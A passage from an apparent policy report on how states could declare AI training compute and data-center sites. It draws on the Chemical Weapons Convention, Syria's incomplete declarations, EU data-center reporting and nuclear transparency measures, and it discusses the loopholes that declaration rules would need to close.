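A plant's output and processes can be valuable secrets, so the convention has a Confidentiality Annex. A state can mark the information it supplies as confidential, and OPCW staff may see only what their work requires. The OPCW may publish general information about how the convention is working, but it usually needs a state's consent to release details about that state.

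The OPCW routinely gives each state's initial and annual declarations to other member governments, but not to the public, which reassures rivals. If a government declared its AI development the same way, foreign ministries would see the declarations, but the arrangement would do little to inform the country's own legislators and citizens, whom Kokotajlo worried about.

The convention uses managed access to protect a plant's sensitive information during inspections. In a challenge inspection, which a state demands when it suspects cheating, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors pick buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. Inspectors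 can still test a pipe for nerve agent when the control panel is covered, but at a data center they would need to examine the computers themselves.

### How members raise doubts

Most inspections are routine and don't imply suspicion. The OPCW says it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2, 10 Schedule 3 and 130 plants making unlisted chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 but warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing them.

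The annex also caps these visits. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, the yearly limit for each country is three inspections plus a number equal to 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such sites could therefore have at most 2% of them inspected in a year. The inspectors give 120 hours' notice and normally stay for a day. They can confirm that a declared plant looks as described, but they do not search the surrounding area for undeclared ones.

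A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask it for clarification, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The other state has ten days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask for more detail or call in experts.

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory or under its control, whether or not the site is declared, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, vote to do so within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and must provide access inside the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. That leaves about five days to clean up, but traces of chemicals can survive a cleaning, and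 inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site. A copy of an AI model would be harder to detect, because an operator could delete it in minutes.

No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since 1997. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources, and it risks retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW's staff cannot step in when governments hesitate. In March 2026, the director-general said of alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative in such a situation. Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections among the ways their proposed coalition would find hidden AI chips. The threat of one may deter some cheating, but no challenge inspection is known to have exposed a secret chemical weapons site.

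### What members destroyed

The convention has worked well for the weapons that members declared. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023. Members had also declared 97 production facilities by then, and inspectors confirmed that the owners had destroyed every one or converted it to peaceful use. The OPCW still visits some of the converted plants, and went to one in Russia and one in Iraq in the months before March 2026.

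In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero credited the Chemical Weapons Convention with helping to rid the world of "entire declared stockpiles". It also blamed Russian operatives for the 2018 Salisbury attack. Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Russia denies responsibility for the attack, but if Britain is right, Russia passed years of inspection and destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in front of witnesses, yet still kept or made a nerve agent it had not declared.

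### Syria's declaration

Syria is the best-documented case of an incomplete declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 27 production facilities and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation removed and destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

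The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to address gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. Assad's government amended the declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to UN News (2025). The team and its successor raised 26 issues, and Syria has resolved seven of them. The other 19 involve potentially large amounts of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

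In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and to settle the outstanding issues with its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. By then the inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they still did not have the missing weapons.

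After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors interview his former weapons experts and copy his records. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these places, and samples from barrels buried at one of them contained chemical warfare agents.

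That same month a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a summary of a Security Council meeting. Russia's delegate criticised the rush to assign blame and said the findings still needed careful checking, free of politics. The new Syrian government, however, accepted the findings. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, telling the Council that Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. Members restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors watched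 Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs.

Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* points out that these bombs were unfilled. Nobody yet knows how much else Assad's government hid, so what inspectors have found so far could be a small remnant or part of something larger. In November 2026, the OPCW's head said that a team had just identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to the Arabic edition of the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

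Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, Assad's former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and the OPCW asked the new authorities to leave them in place. When an OPCW team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The Syrian authorities opened an investigation.

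The inspectors could prove little while the government that had lied was still in power. The declaration gave them 26 precise questions, but the evidence that led them to particular hidden weapons came largely from insiders and archives, more than eleven years later. This matters for an AI declaration because a secret megaproject could finish its work in a fraction of that time.

### What an AI declaration could borrow

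The double threshold is the easiest feature to adapt. The register proposed earlier already has a version of it, requiring an entry for any run above 10^25 FLOP and advance notice above 10^26. Without inspectors, the higher threshold has to trigger something other than inspection, such as more detail or earlier notice. Setting the thresholds far apart helps because an operator whose runs are growing would usually appear in the register before reaching the size that worries other states most.

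The register might also work better on the timetable used for chemical forecasts. A state could publish a list of the large runs it expects, with their sizes given as ranges, about 60 days before each year begins. The notices before each run would then cover anything the forecast left out. Plans change, so a large run announced only in a notice would not breach the pledge, but several in a row would suggest the state was hiding its plans.

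Nil declarations would matter most for military and intelligence computing. If a government's armed forces hold no data center above the threshold, the government should have to state this every year. New ministers and officials would then have to sign the claim, and one of them may refuse.

Every member of the convention must also name a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and other members. It usually collects the figures from companies, under a domestic law that requires them to report. An AI declaration needs such an office too, so that foreign governments know whom to ask about an entry. Even without a treaty, the declaring state could require the office to reply within ten days, the convention's deadline.

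Syria's 20 amendments suggest that a state should also keep old versions of its declaration public beside the new ones. An honest state will need to correct its figures, and punishing every correction would encourage it to leave errors alone. But readers should be able to see what changed and when, because a site added a week after a newspaper wrote about it looks very different from one the state added unprompted.

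### Without a ban or inspectors

Chemical weapons declarations support a ban on the weapons themselves. Finding a single undeclared sarin bomb can establish that a state has broken the convention, because the bomb is illegal however it got there. A data center and its equipment are legal, so a government caught leaving a site off its declaration could add it to the next one and blame a clerical error. Assad's government repeatedly corrected its declaration even though the weapons were forbidden, and a state could more easily excuse an omission if what it left out was legal.

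The ban also gives the chemical system an end point. Once inspectors have watched a state destroy a declared stockpile, they can concentrate on whether anyone is making more. But AI computing keeps growing, so each declaration would cover more and newer machines than the last.

A state that makes a pledge on its own has no inspectors to check it unless it invites them. The OPCW's inspectors didn't find Assad's hidden chemical weapons while he ruled, but they confirmed what he had declared, collected samples and kept a public record of the contradictions in his declarations for over a decade. Outsiders checking a unilateral pledge would have to do that work without access to the sites.

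Governments also value membership of the convention, so losing it can serve as a penalty. Syria lost its vote in 2021, and its new government worked to get it back. A state that made an AI pledge on its own would have no such vote, so this penalty would not be available.

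## Declaring data-center sites

A data center is easier to declare than a training run because it stays in one place, as a chemical plant does. A large one takes a year or more to build, needs a high-capacity connection to the power grid, and outlasts the models trained in it. A very large secret project has to keep its chips somewhere, so a complete list of sites would include its location. But most data centers have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the state has to decide which ones to declare.

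From here on, the example state's three sites hold 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 H100-equivalents. Earlier examples gave the smallest site 20,000 chips, but a more uneven split is a harder test. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the power for servers, cabling and cooling, the sites need 112, 21 and 7 megawatts (MW).

### Which sites belong on the list

Electrical power is the easiest threshold for outsiders to check, because a grid company usually has to deliver the power and the site has to release it as heat. A power threshold covers every large site, whatever its machines are doing, so the list would include many that belong to banks and video-streaming companies. It also lets more AI computing go undeclared as chips improve. If a new generation does twice as much arithmetic per watt, a site just under the threshold can double its computing without appearing on the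 list.

"Power" also needs a definition. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets out what EU data centers must report, uses installed demand, meaning the nominal draw of all the equipment in the computer rooms. It separately defines rated load as the most that the building's power supply and cooling can handle. Germany uses the size of the grid connection, according to the trade association EUDCA.

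These measures can differ widely. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, from a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites a finding that data centers in the Netherlands use only around a third of the grid capacity they have reserved. Rated load is the best measure to declare because it limits how many chips the site could run, and a state can't lower it by delaying a chip delivery until after the count.

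A threshold in H100-equivalents is closer to what other governments worry about. At 40% utilisation, about 800 chips would take a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the size at which the proposed register of runs starts, and 1,000 chips would take nearly ten months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a threshold of 1,000 chips would leave some margin.

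The drawback is that nobody can count the chips from outside the building, and the operator may not know the number either. In a colocation center, customers rent space and install their own machines. EU rules require the operator to collect the customers' figures, but Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, said this requirement had "proved to be unworkable".

Network speed would separate AI clusters from ordinary web hosting, because chips that train one model together exchange data constantly. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 combined it with computing power. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a peak of 10^20 operations a second. The example state's 100,000 chips reach 9.9 × 10^19 at 16-bit precision, so on that count it could have put all of them in one building and reported nothing. (The order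 did not specify a precision, and the 8-bit figure would be double.)

Network speed alone would be a poor threshold. Outsiders can't see the cables, an operator can replace them, and some AI development work doesn't need fast ones. In reinforcement learning, for example, separate groups of machines can generate the model's attempts at problems with fairly little communication between them.

A workable rule would require a state to declare every site with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents installed or a rated load of at least 2 MW. The power threshold would cover sites whose operators don't know, or won't say, what their customers have installed. Two megawatts could power about 1,400 H100s, which would need nearly seven months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule would still exclude many ordinary data centers, since the median site in the European Commission's *First Technical Report* (2025) on the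 EU scheme had 1.3 MW installed.

### What the state would enter

The example state's smallest site makes the most interesting entry if it belongs to the armed forces.

| Field | Entry for the smallest site | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Centre of the site, to within 100 metres | Satellite images |
| Owner | Defence ministry | Land register |
| Operator | A private contractor | The contractor's accounts |
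| Main users | Army research office, 90% of chip time; a university, 10% | Register of training runs |
| Power capacity | 7 MW rated load | Size of the grid connection |
| AI chips | 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | National chip account |
| Construction stage | Operating since May 2025, no extension planned | Building permits, satellite images |
| Defence or intelligence tenant | Yes | Defence budget |

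Declaring the chip count as a range conceals less if the state also declares an exact power capacity. At 1.4 kW per chip, 7 MW can run at most 5,000 H100s, so a reader can rule out the upper half of the range unless the site has more efficient chips. To obscure the chip count, the state would have to give its power capacity as a range too.

The declaration should name as owner whoever ultimately controls the property, because a shell company's name is useless to an analyst. SOMO cites news reports that companies such as Meta have hidden their identities while building and operating data centers. The declaration should also answer yes or no to whether the site has defence or intelligence tenants, however little of the site they use. If the question covered only "main" users, an agency could spread its work across ten sites and go undeclared at all of them.

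This entry would also raise a question about the ninety-day run registered earlier, which used all three sites but named no military customer. Perhaps the army lent its chips to the science ministry for the spring. Other governments would want the state to explain the discrepancy, and they could ask only because it had filed both entries.

### The European Union's register

The European Union already keeps something close to a list of data-center sites, though its purpose is to save energy. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report once a year to a European database. They give the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date, along with its power, floor area, energy use and water use. The threshold is low enough for almost any list meant to track AI development, because at 1.4 kW a chip, 500 kW is about 360 chips, which would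 need more than two years to perform 10^25 FLOP.

In the first round of reporting, only 770 data centers reported, or 35% of the estimated total, according to the Commission's technical report. Six member states had no reports, and five more had fewer than three. Reporting was this low even though it was legally required and most operators presumably had nothing to hide. It will likely improve as the scheme matures, but gaps this large would help a state hide a site, because one more missing entry would look like late paperwork.

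The estimated total came mainly from a commercial directory, which relies largely on operators to submit their own listings. The estimate is good enough for measuring how many ordinary companies forgot to report, but it doesn't help detect a site whose operator stays out of both the directory and the database.

The entries that did arrive contained errors. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the report, described sites whose computing equipment supposedly used more energy than the whole building. The report's averages also look odd. Average installed demand was about 17 MW, enough to consume 150 gigawatt-hours in a year, but average consumption by computing equipment was only about 15 gigawatt-hours, a tenth of that maximum. For the median site, the same comparison gives nearly half of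 the maximum, which is believable. The two averages may cover different sets of sites, but a tenth is so low that some operators probably entered the wrong unit.

Few people can check a single site this way, because the regulation keeps each site's figures confidential. The Commission sees the figures for every site, a member state sees only those for sites on its own territory, and the public sees only national and EU totals. France can't look up the figures for a German data center, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely see one another's declarations.

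*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced the confidentiality clause to lobbying by Microsoft and the industry group DigitalEurope. In 2025, a Commission official told national authorities that the Commission had so far refused every media and public request for the data, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. By May 2026, EU lawmakers were asking the Commission to drop the clause (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*).

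Some of this may change. In September 2026 the Commission proposed public labels for individual data centers above 500 kW, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Judging by the contents listed in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, by the law firm Linklaters, the labels will grade how efficiently a site uses energy and water but will not show how many chips it has. Defence sites are exempt.

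### The military exemption

The defence exemption comes from the law behind the scheme, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023). Article 12 exempts data centers used for defence and civil protection, or providing services "exclusively with the final aim of" those things. It is unclear whether "exclusively" also applies to the first group. If it doesn't, a commercial data center with one army customer might claim the exemption. National versions can exempt more sites. *Energy challenges for data centers*, a guide by the software company Tennaxia, describes French provisions that also exempt sites run by operators of critical infrastructure.

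Suppose the example state copied the exemption and left its 7 MW military site off the list. The site has only 5% of the country's chips, but those 5,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform about 2.0 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 59 days. The army could complete six such runs a year at a site the state had never declared to other governments.

An exemption based on a site's purpose also sets no limit on how many chips it can cover. If the state handed its 112 MW site to the defence ministry, it could take four-fifths of its chips off the list without breaking the rules. A pledge not to run a secret military project can't reasonably exempt military sites.

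Some armed forces will still refuse to give locations. The state could then publish ranges for the number of military sites above the threshold and their combined computing capacity, such as one to three sites with a total of 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders would learn much less from this than from a full entry for each site, because they couldn't match the total to a building. But they could still find evidence that the declaration was false. If journalists found an army data center drawing 50 MW, the state couldn't claim it was part of the declared total, because 10,000 H100-equivalents need far less power.

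### Sites that answer to more than one government

A list of everything "on its territory or under its control" may not be exhaustive if a data center has a foreign operator. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, presented at the IASEAI'26 conference on safe and ethical AI, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which governments could claim legal authority over data centers outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, accounting for about $360 billion of investment.

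A government can claim authority over a data center because it is in the government's territory or because a company from that country runs it. US companies operated only 18% of data-center projects outside the United States, but 48% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, and companies from the host country 11%. Another estimate puts 54% of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. Richardson and colleagues added 48% of the remaining capacity to that share and calculated that the US government could have some legal authority over roughly 76% of the world's total.

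The paper acknowledges that this figure is uncertain. It could be too high, because it uses money as a proxy for computing capacity and public information on Chinese data centers is thin. But the paper identifies no operator for 53% of the projects, worth 36% of the total, and if US companies run those in the same proportion as the rest, the American share is nearly 90%. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, since the host government may refuse to cooperate.

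The missing operators matter more for a declaration than the 76%. Eight researchers using a systematic method could not identify the operators of more than half the projects they found. Outsiders would therefore learn a good deal from an official list of each site's owner, operator and main users, even about sites they already knew.

As with training runs, capacity rented abroad needs an entry from more than one state. If the example state's defence ministry rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia from an American company, it should declare them as computing under its control. Malaysia could list the site, and the United States could ask the company for its records. If the ministry leaves the chips out, Malaysia or the United States may reveal them, but only if at least one of them publishes something, which neither currently has to do.

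The entry should give the highest number of chips the ministry rented at any one time in the year. A count on a fixed day would be easy to evade, because the ministry could rent the 5,000 chips on 1 February, finish a run of 10^25 FLOP by the end of March and return the chips before the count.

If a host state's officials can't enter a data-center site without permission, the state that runs the site should declare it, because only that state can say what is inside. This rule covers embassies, but they are a smaller problem in practice, since a thousand chips would draw 1.4 MW, which would be conspicuous in an office building. The rule matters more for overseas military bases and for special arrangements such as Estonia's "data embassy", a government data center in Luxembourg with legal protection similar to an embassy's.

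### Supercomputers, split sites and building sites

Scientific supercomputers often use the same chips as AI companies. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so on paper it has more computing power for AI than the second-largest AI site in the example state. At 40% utilisation, which its owners might not achieve, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months.

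The state should list every chip that could train a large model, whatever its current use, and give the share of time spent on AI, other science and weapons work. Outsiders can't check those shares without the machines' logs, but they would become suspicious if a laboratory whose supercomputer was listed as mainly for climate research started hiring hundreds of language-model engineers. Governments will be tempted to leave such machines out. Richardson and colleagues found that some already deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers.

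The easiest way to avoid a threshold is to divide a site into smaller buildings. The example state could spread its 7 MW site over fifteen buildings, each with about 333 chips and drawing 470 kW, which is below the EU's 500 kW threshold. The EU regulation partly addresses this by treating a group of structures as one data center. But it also requires separate reports when the locations differ, and on a campus with several data centers, each operator reports its own. A determined state would therefore give each building a different address and operator.

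Under the proposed rule of 1,000 chips or 2 MW, splitting a site among six buildings would be enough to avoid declaring it. To prevent this, the state could promise to count buildings together, however far apart they are, if they share a main user or if private links above a certain speed connect them. Network speed works better as a test for grouping buildings than as a threshold for declaring them. An operator could slow the links between its buildings to escape the speed test, but that would make them worse at training a model together, and they would still be counted together because they share a main user.

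Declaration rules need to set a deadline for declaring sites under construction. EU operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, so a data center that opens on 1 January 2027 first appears in May 2028. By then, even 5,000 chips could have completed eight runs of 10^25 FLOP each. The EU's method also hides growth, because operators whose installed power changes during the year report a weighted average. A 7 MW site that expanded to 112 MW at the start of December would report about 16 MW.

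The Commission's March 2026 draft rules let operators choose whether to report sites under construction, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. A declaration should require this reporting, as nuclear inspectors do for new nuclear facilities. The entry could be due when the developer applies for a grid connection or starts groundworks, whichever comes first. For a government site that needs no application, it could be due when a ministry commits the money. The state would give the final planned power then and update the entry within thirty days of installing the first chips, since a finished but empty hall can be filled quickly.

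Many of these early entries would turn out wrong for innocent reasons. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, including delays and cancellations, for 12% of the projects they studied. A site that stays "under construction" for five years while drawing 50 MW would be harder to explain innocently.

### A list of targets

States planning the sabotage or strikes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict could use the same list to choose targets. An entry with coordinates, power capacity and a note that the army is a tenant would make this easier. The list might help terrorists even more, since they have no spy satellites. The note about tenants could also put commercial operators at risk, because the laws of war protect civilian buildings only as long as they don't make an effective contribution to military action. A cloud company with one small defence contract would therefore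 have good reason to object to the public listing of a military tenant at its site.

Listing the biggest sites, though, reveals very little. A 112 MW data center needs a substation, rows of cooling equipment and a large construction crew, so analysts can find it in satellite images, and its owner has often already announced it. Richardson and colleagues built their whole dataset from news articles, government announcements and industry reports. The US government even discloses that the computer it uses to simulate its nuclear weapons is in Livermore.

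Rivals are less likely to know about smaller sites already, so declaring them carries more risk. A 7 MW site could pass for an ordinary commercial data center, and a rival may well not know that it exists or that the army uses it. But declaring such sites would also tell other governments something new. A state that lists only what everyone can already see takes no risk and earns hardly any trust.

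Publishing less precise locations would help protect the sites from some attackers. The state could publish only each site's municipality, the one location detail on the EU's form, and give exact coordinates in confidence to selected governments, as India and Pakistan do with their nuclear sites. This would keep the coordinates from terrorists but not from the rival most able to launch a strike. Legislators and citizens would still know roughly where the sites were and who used them.

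The two governments could also promise not to attack any site on each other's lists. Each would then have a reason to list its hidden sites, because the promise would not cover undeclared data centers. But a state making its declaration alone would have to decide how much to publish without that protection.

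## Nuclear transparency measures that states have accepted

Nuclear-armed states have already tried much of what a one-sided AI declaration would involve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and exempts them from the inspections it requires of every other member. All the declarations these five have made about their plutonium, warheads and plants were voluntary. They published some on their own and exchanged the rest under agreements they were free to refuse.

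| Measure | What the state declares | Who sees it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium guidelines, 1997 | Tonnes of civil plutonium | Everyone | Yearly |
| Warhead totals | Number of warheads, or a ceiling | Everyone | When the government chooses |
| Voluntary-offer safeguards | Civilian plants open to inspection | International inspectors | When the list changes |
| Additional Protocol | Buildings, research, equipment and plans | International inspectors | Yearly, with exports every quarter |
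| START and New START | Missiles, bombers, warheads and bases | The other party, with some figures public | Every six months, plus notices of changes |

### Civil plutonium

On 1 December 1997 eight governments sent almost identical notes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. France had sent its own three days earlier. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), which diplomats call INFCIRC/549, reprints the notes from the five nuclear-armed states and from Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Without signing a treaty, each government described the policies it had "decided to adopt" and hoped that other states handling plutonium would do the same. Governments could declare their AI development in the same way, by agreeing on a form and each filing it separately.

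Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium. Once a plant has separated the plutonium from the spent fuel, it can go into new fuel or into bombs. The guidelines therefore call for a yearly statement of each government's separated civil plutonium as of 31 December. The form has four main lines, for stores at reprocessing plants, material in fuel factories, finished fuel, and anything held elsewhere. A second form is for estimates of the plutonium still inside spent fuel. Governments also promise occasional statements of their nuclear strategy.

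The forms give national totals without naming sites. Governments round their separated plutonium to the nearest 100 kg, which can hide almost 50 kg, or about six bombs' worth at the IAEA's figure of roughly 8 kg per bomb. If the example state rounded its chips to the nearest 10,000, it could add nearly 5,000 to its 100,000, as many as its whole military site holds, without changing the published total.

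A state does not report plutonium in its weapons programme on the form until it decides that it no longer needs the material for defence. China and Russia narrowed the commitment further in their notes, promising to report former military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful uses. China also left out the spent-fuel estimate. An AI declaration limited to civilian computing would have the same weakness, because the state would decide which chips were civilian.

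*2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) put the total declared plutonium at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024. Britain owned 116.8 tonnes, France 99.3, Russia 66.1, the United States 49.4 and Japan 44.4. Analysts believe that most of the American plutonium is in weapon components, so a government can publicly declare former military material if it chooses.

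Some of these entries can be checked against one another, because the form has separate lines for foreign plutonium held in the country and for the state's own plutonium held abroad. Japan declared 14.1 tonnes in France and 21.7 tonnes in Britain. France declared about 14.5 tonnes of foreign plutonium and Britain 24.1 tonnes, so each total is large enough to include Japan's share, and the entries are consistent. The same two lines could also work for AI computing that one state rents in another.

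Compliance has been good but uneven. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, called the system mature but noted that Germany and Belgium left out some details on foreign-owned plutonium. The United States skipped its report for 2023, though its next one gave some of the missing figures. Britain, France and Germany go beyond the guidelines by also reporting their civil stocks of highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material.

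### China stops reporting

In its last report, China declared 40.9 kg of separated plutonium at the end of 2016. By 2 March 2026, it had not filed a report for any of the eight years since, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

China's last report declared only about five bombs' worth of plutonium, but around the time it stopped reporting, it began building two plants to separate plutonium from spent fuel. An American non-proliferation group found the plants in satellite images, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank. China was also building a fast reactor, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst in Geneva, told The Japan Times (2023) that the reactor programme might be purely civilian but that the end of the reports made him nervous.

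China's failure to report was noticeable only because it had reported every year until then. Fixed filing dates are therefore useful in an AI declaration even if the state later stops filing, because other governments will notice the missing entry and ask why.

The guidelines include no penalty for a government that stops reporting, and China has not had to explain itself to any court or inspectorate. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that states should increase transparency voluntarily and in light of their own security. It would also be hard to show that China broke a legal duty, because its 1997 note says that it "intends to publish" regular information, and a one-sided statement is legally binding only if the state clearly intends to be bound. An AI pledge would need the firmer wording and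 the notice period described earlier.

### Warhead totals

The United States has published the size of its nuclear stockpile on and off. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the government disclosed the total from 2010 to 2018, the Trump administration stopped in 2019, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021 but then withheld new figures until 2024. Observers expected the secretary of state to announce the latest number at an NPT conference in August 2022, but he gave only a vague percentage reduction since 1967. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* suggests that this was a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

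Both administrations were criticising other countries' secrecy at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* pointed out that the Trump administration complained of China's "secretive, nuclear crash buildup" while hiding the size of its own stockpile. A government that wants others to declare their AI chips will be open to similar criticism if it withholds its own count.

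Britain has never published how many warheads it has, only ceilings and some figures for the weapons ready for use. In 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260, having earlier planned to cut the stockpile to 180. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021) also ended the publication of figures for the operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. It argued that ambiguity makes an attacker's calculations harder and so reduces the risk of a first strike. A commentary published by BASIC, a London think tank, replied that this was secrecy rather than ambiguity, and would let the government change policy without publicity.

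Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Britain has 225 warheads, so it could add 35 without breaching the ceiling or telling anyone. A ceiling on AI chips would allow similar undisclosed growth. If the example state promised to stay below 150,000 H100-equivalents, it could increase its computing by half and still keep the promise.

France followed in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in its arsenal and said in the same speech that France would no longer give figures for it (Flatoff, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026). France had kept to a strict ceiling and been open about its total for decades, according to Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026).

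Britain and France disclosed fewer figures when they decided to allow more warheads, and China stopped reporting plutonium around the time it started building plants to produce more. The American stockpile, however, barely changed during the years of secrecy, falling 2% from 3,822 warheads in September 2017 to 3,748 in September 2023. If a state stopped publishing its chip count, other governments would be right to ask why, but they couldn't infer that it was building a secret megaproject.

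### Whether the totals told rivals anything new

Independent analysts already had a good idea of the American total. When the government released the figure of 3,748 warheads in 2024, the Federation of American Scientists had estimated 3,708, an error of about 1%, and its 2021 estimate was off by 50. Foreign intelligence services, with their own satellites and spies, presumably did at least as well. On this evidence, adversaries learned almost nothing from publication.

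The federation cited the accuracy of its estimate to argue for publication, since a number that outsiders already know can't give an enemy much advantage. But a rival also learns little from having its own estimate confirmed, which limits the benefit of publication.

Outsiders' estimates were much less accurate for retired weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* had estimated that 1,336 retired warheads were waiting for dismantlement, a third below the roughly 2,000 that the government disclosed. The United States had dismantled only 69 warheads in the previous year, the fewest since 1994, so the backlog was shrinking more slowly than analysts had assumed. Members of Congress could use that figure to ask why dismantlement was so slow, regardless of what Russia already knew.

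The good estimates also depended partly on earlier disclosures. Kristensen and colleagues say that their American figure rests on real numbers, while those for several other nuclear-armed states are highly uncertain. For example, they estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads, although it has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200. Israel's secrecy leaves a much wider range than the 1% for the United States.

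AI chips would probably follow a similar pattern. Analysts can estimate from sales reports and announcements what large public companies have bought, so an official count of those chips would add little. They would have more trouble counting chips in storage, older chips that an army bought secondhand, and machines that had moved between agencies. A declaration should therefore list chips in use, in storage and retired separately, and give the number the state scrapped during the year.

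### Civilian plants that nuclear powers open to inspectors

NPT members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the accounts, and the IAEA calls these checks safeguards. In the 1960s, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their companies but not their American competitors. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson therefore offered to let the same inspectors into American nuclear plants, except those with direct national security significance. The other four nuclear-armed NPT members later made similar offers.

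Under such a voluntary offer, the state lists eligible plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The state can change the list, and the IAEA inspects only a small part of it because its budget is limited. China says it has submitted 30 facilities, including power and research reactors, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line. Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes of declared civil plutonium are under international safeguards, including those applied by the European Union's nuclear inspectors.

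These inspections reveal almost nothing about secret weapons work, because the state decides what to offer for inspection. Their main benefit is fairness, and they also let inspectors practise at advanced plants. A government could similarly invite foreign experts to count the chips in a few of its civilian data centers. That would test whether the entries for those data centers are correct, but not whether the list is complete. It might also show other states that such visits are tolerable.

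### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

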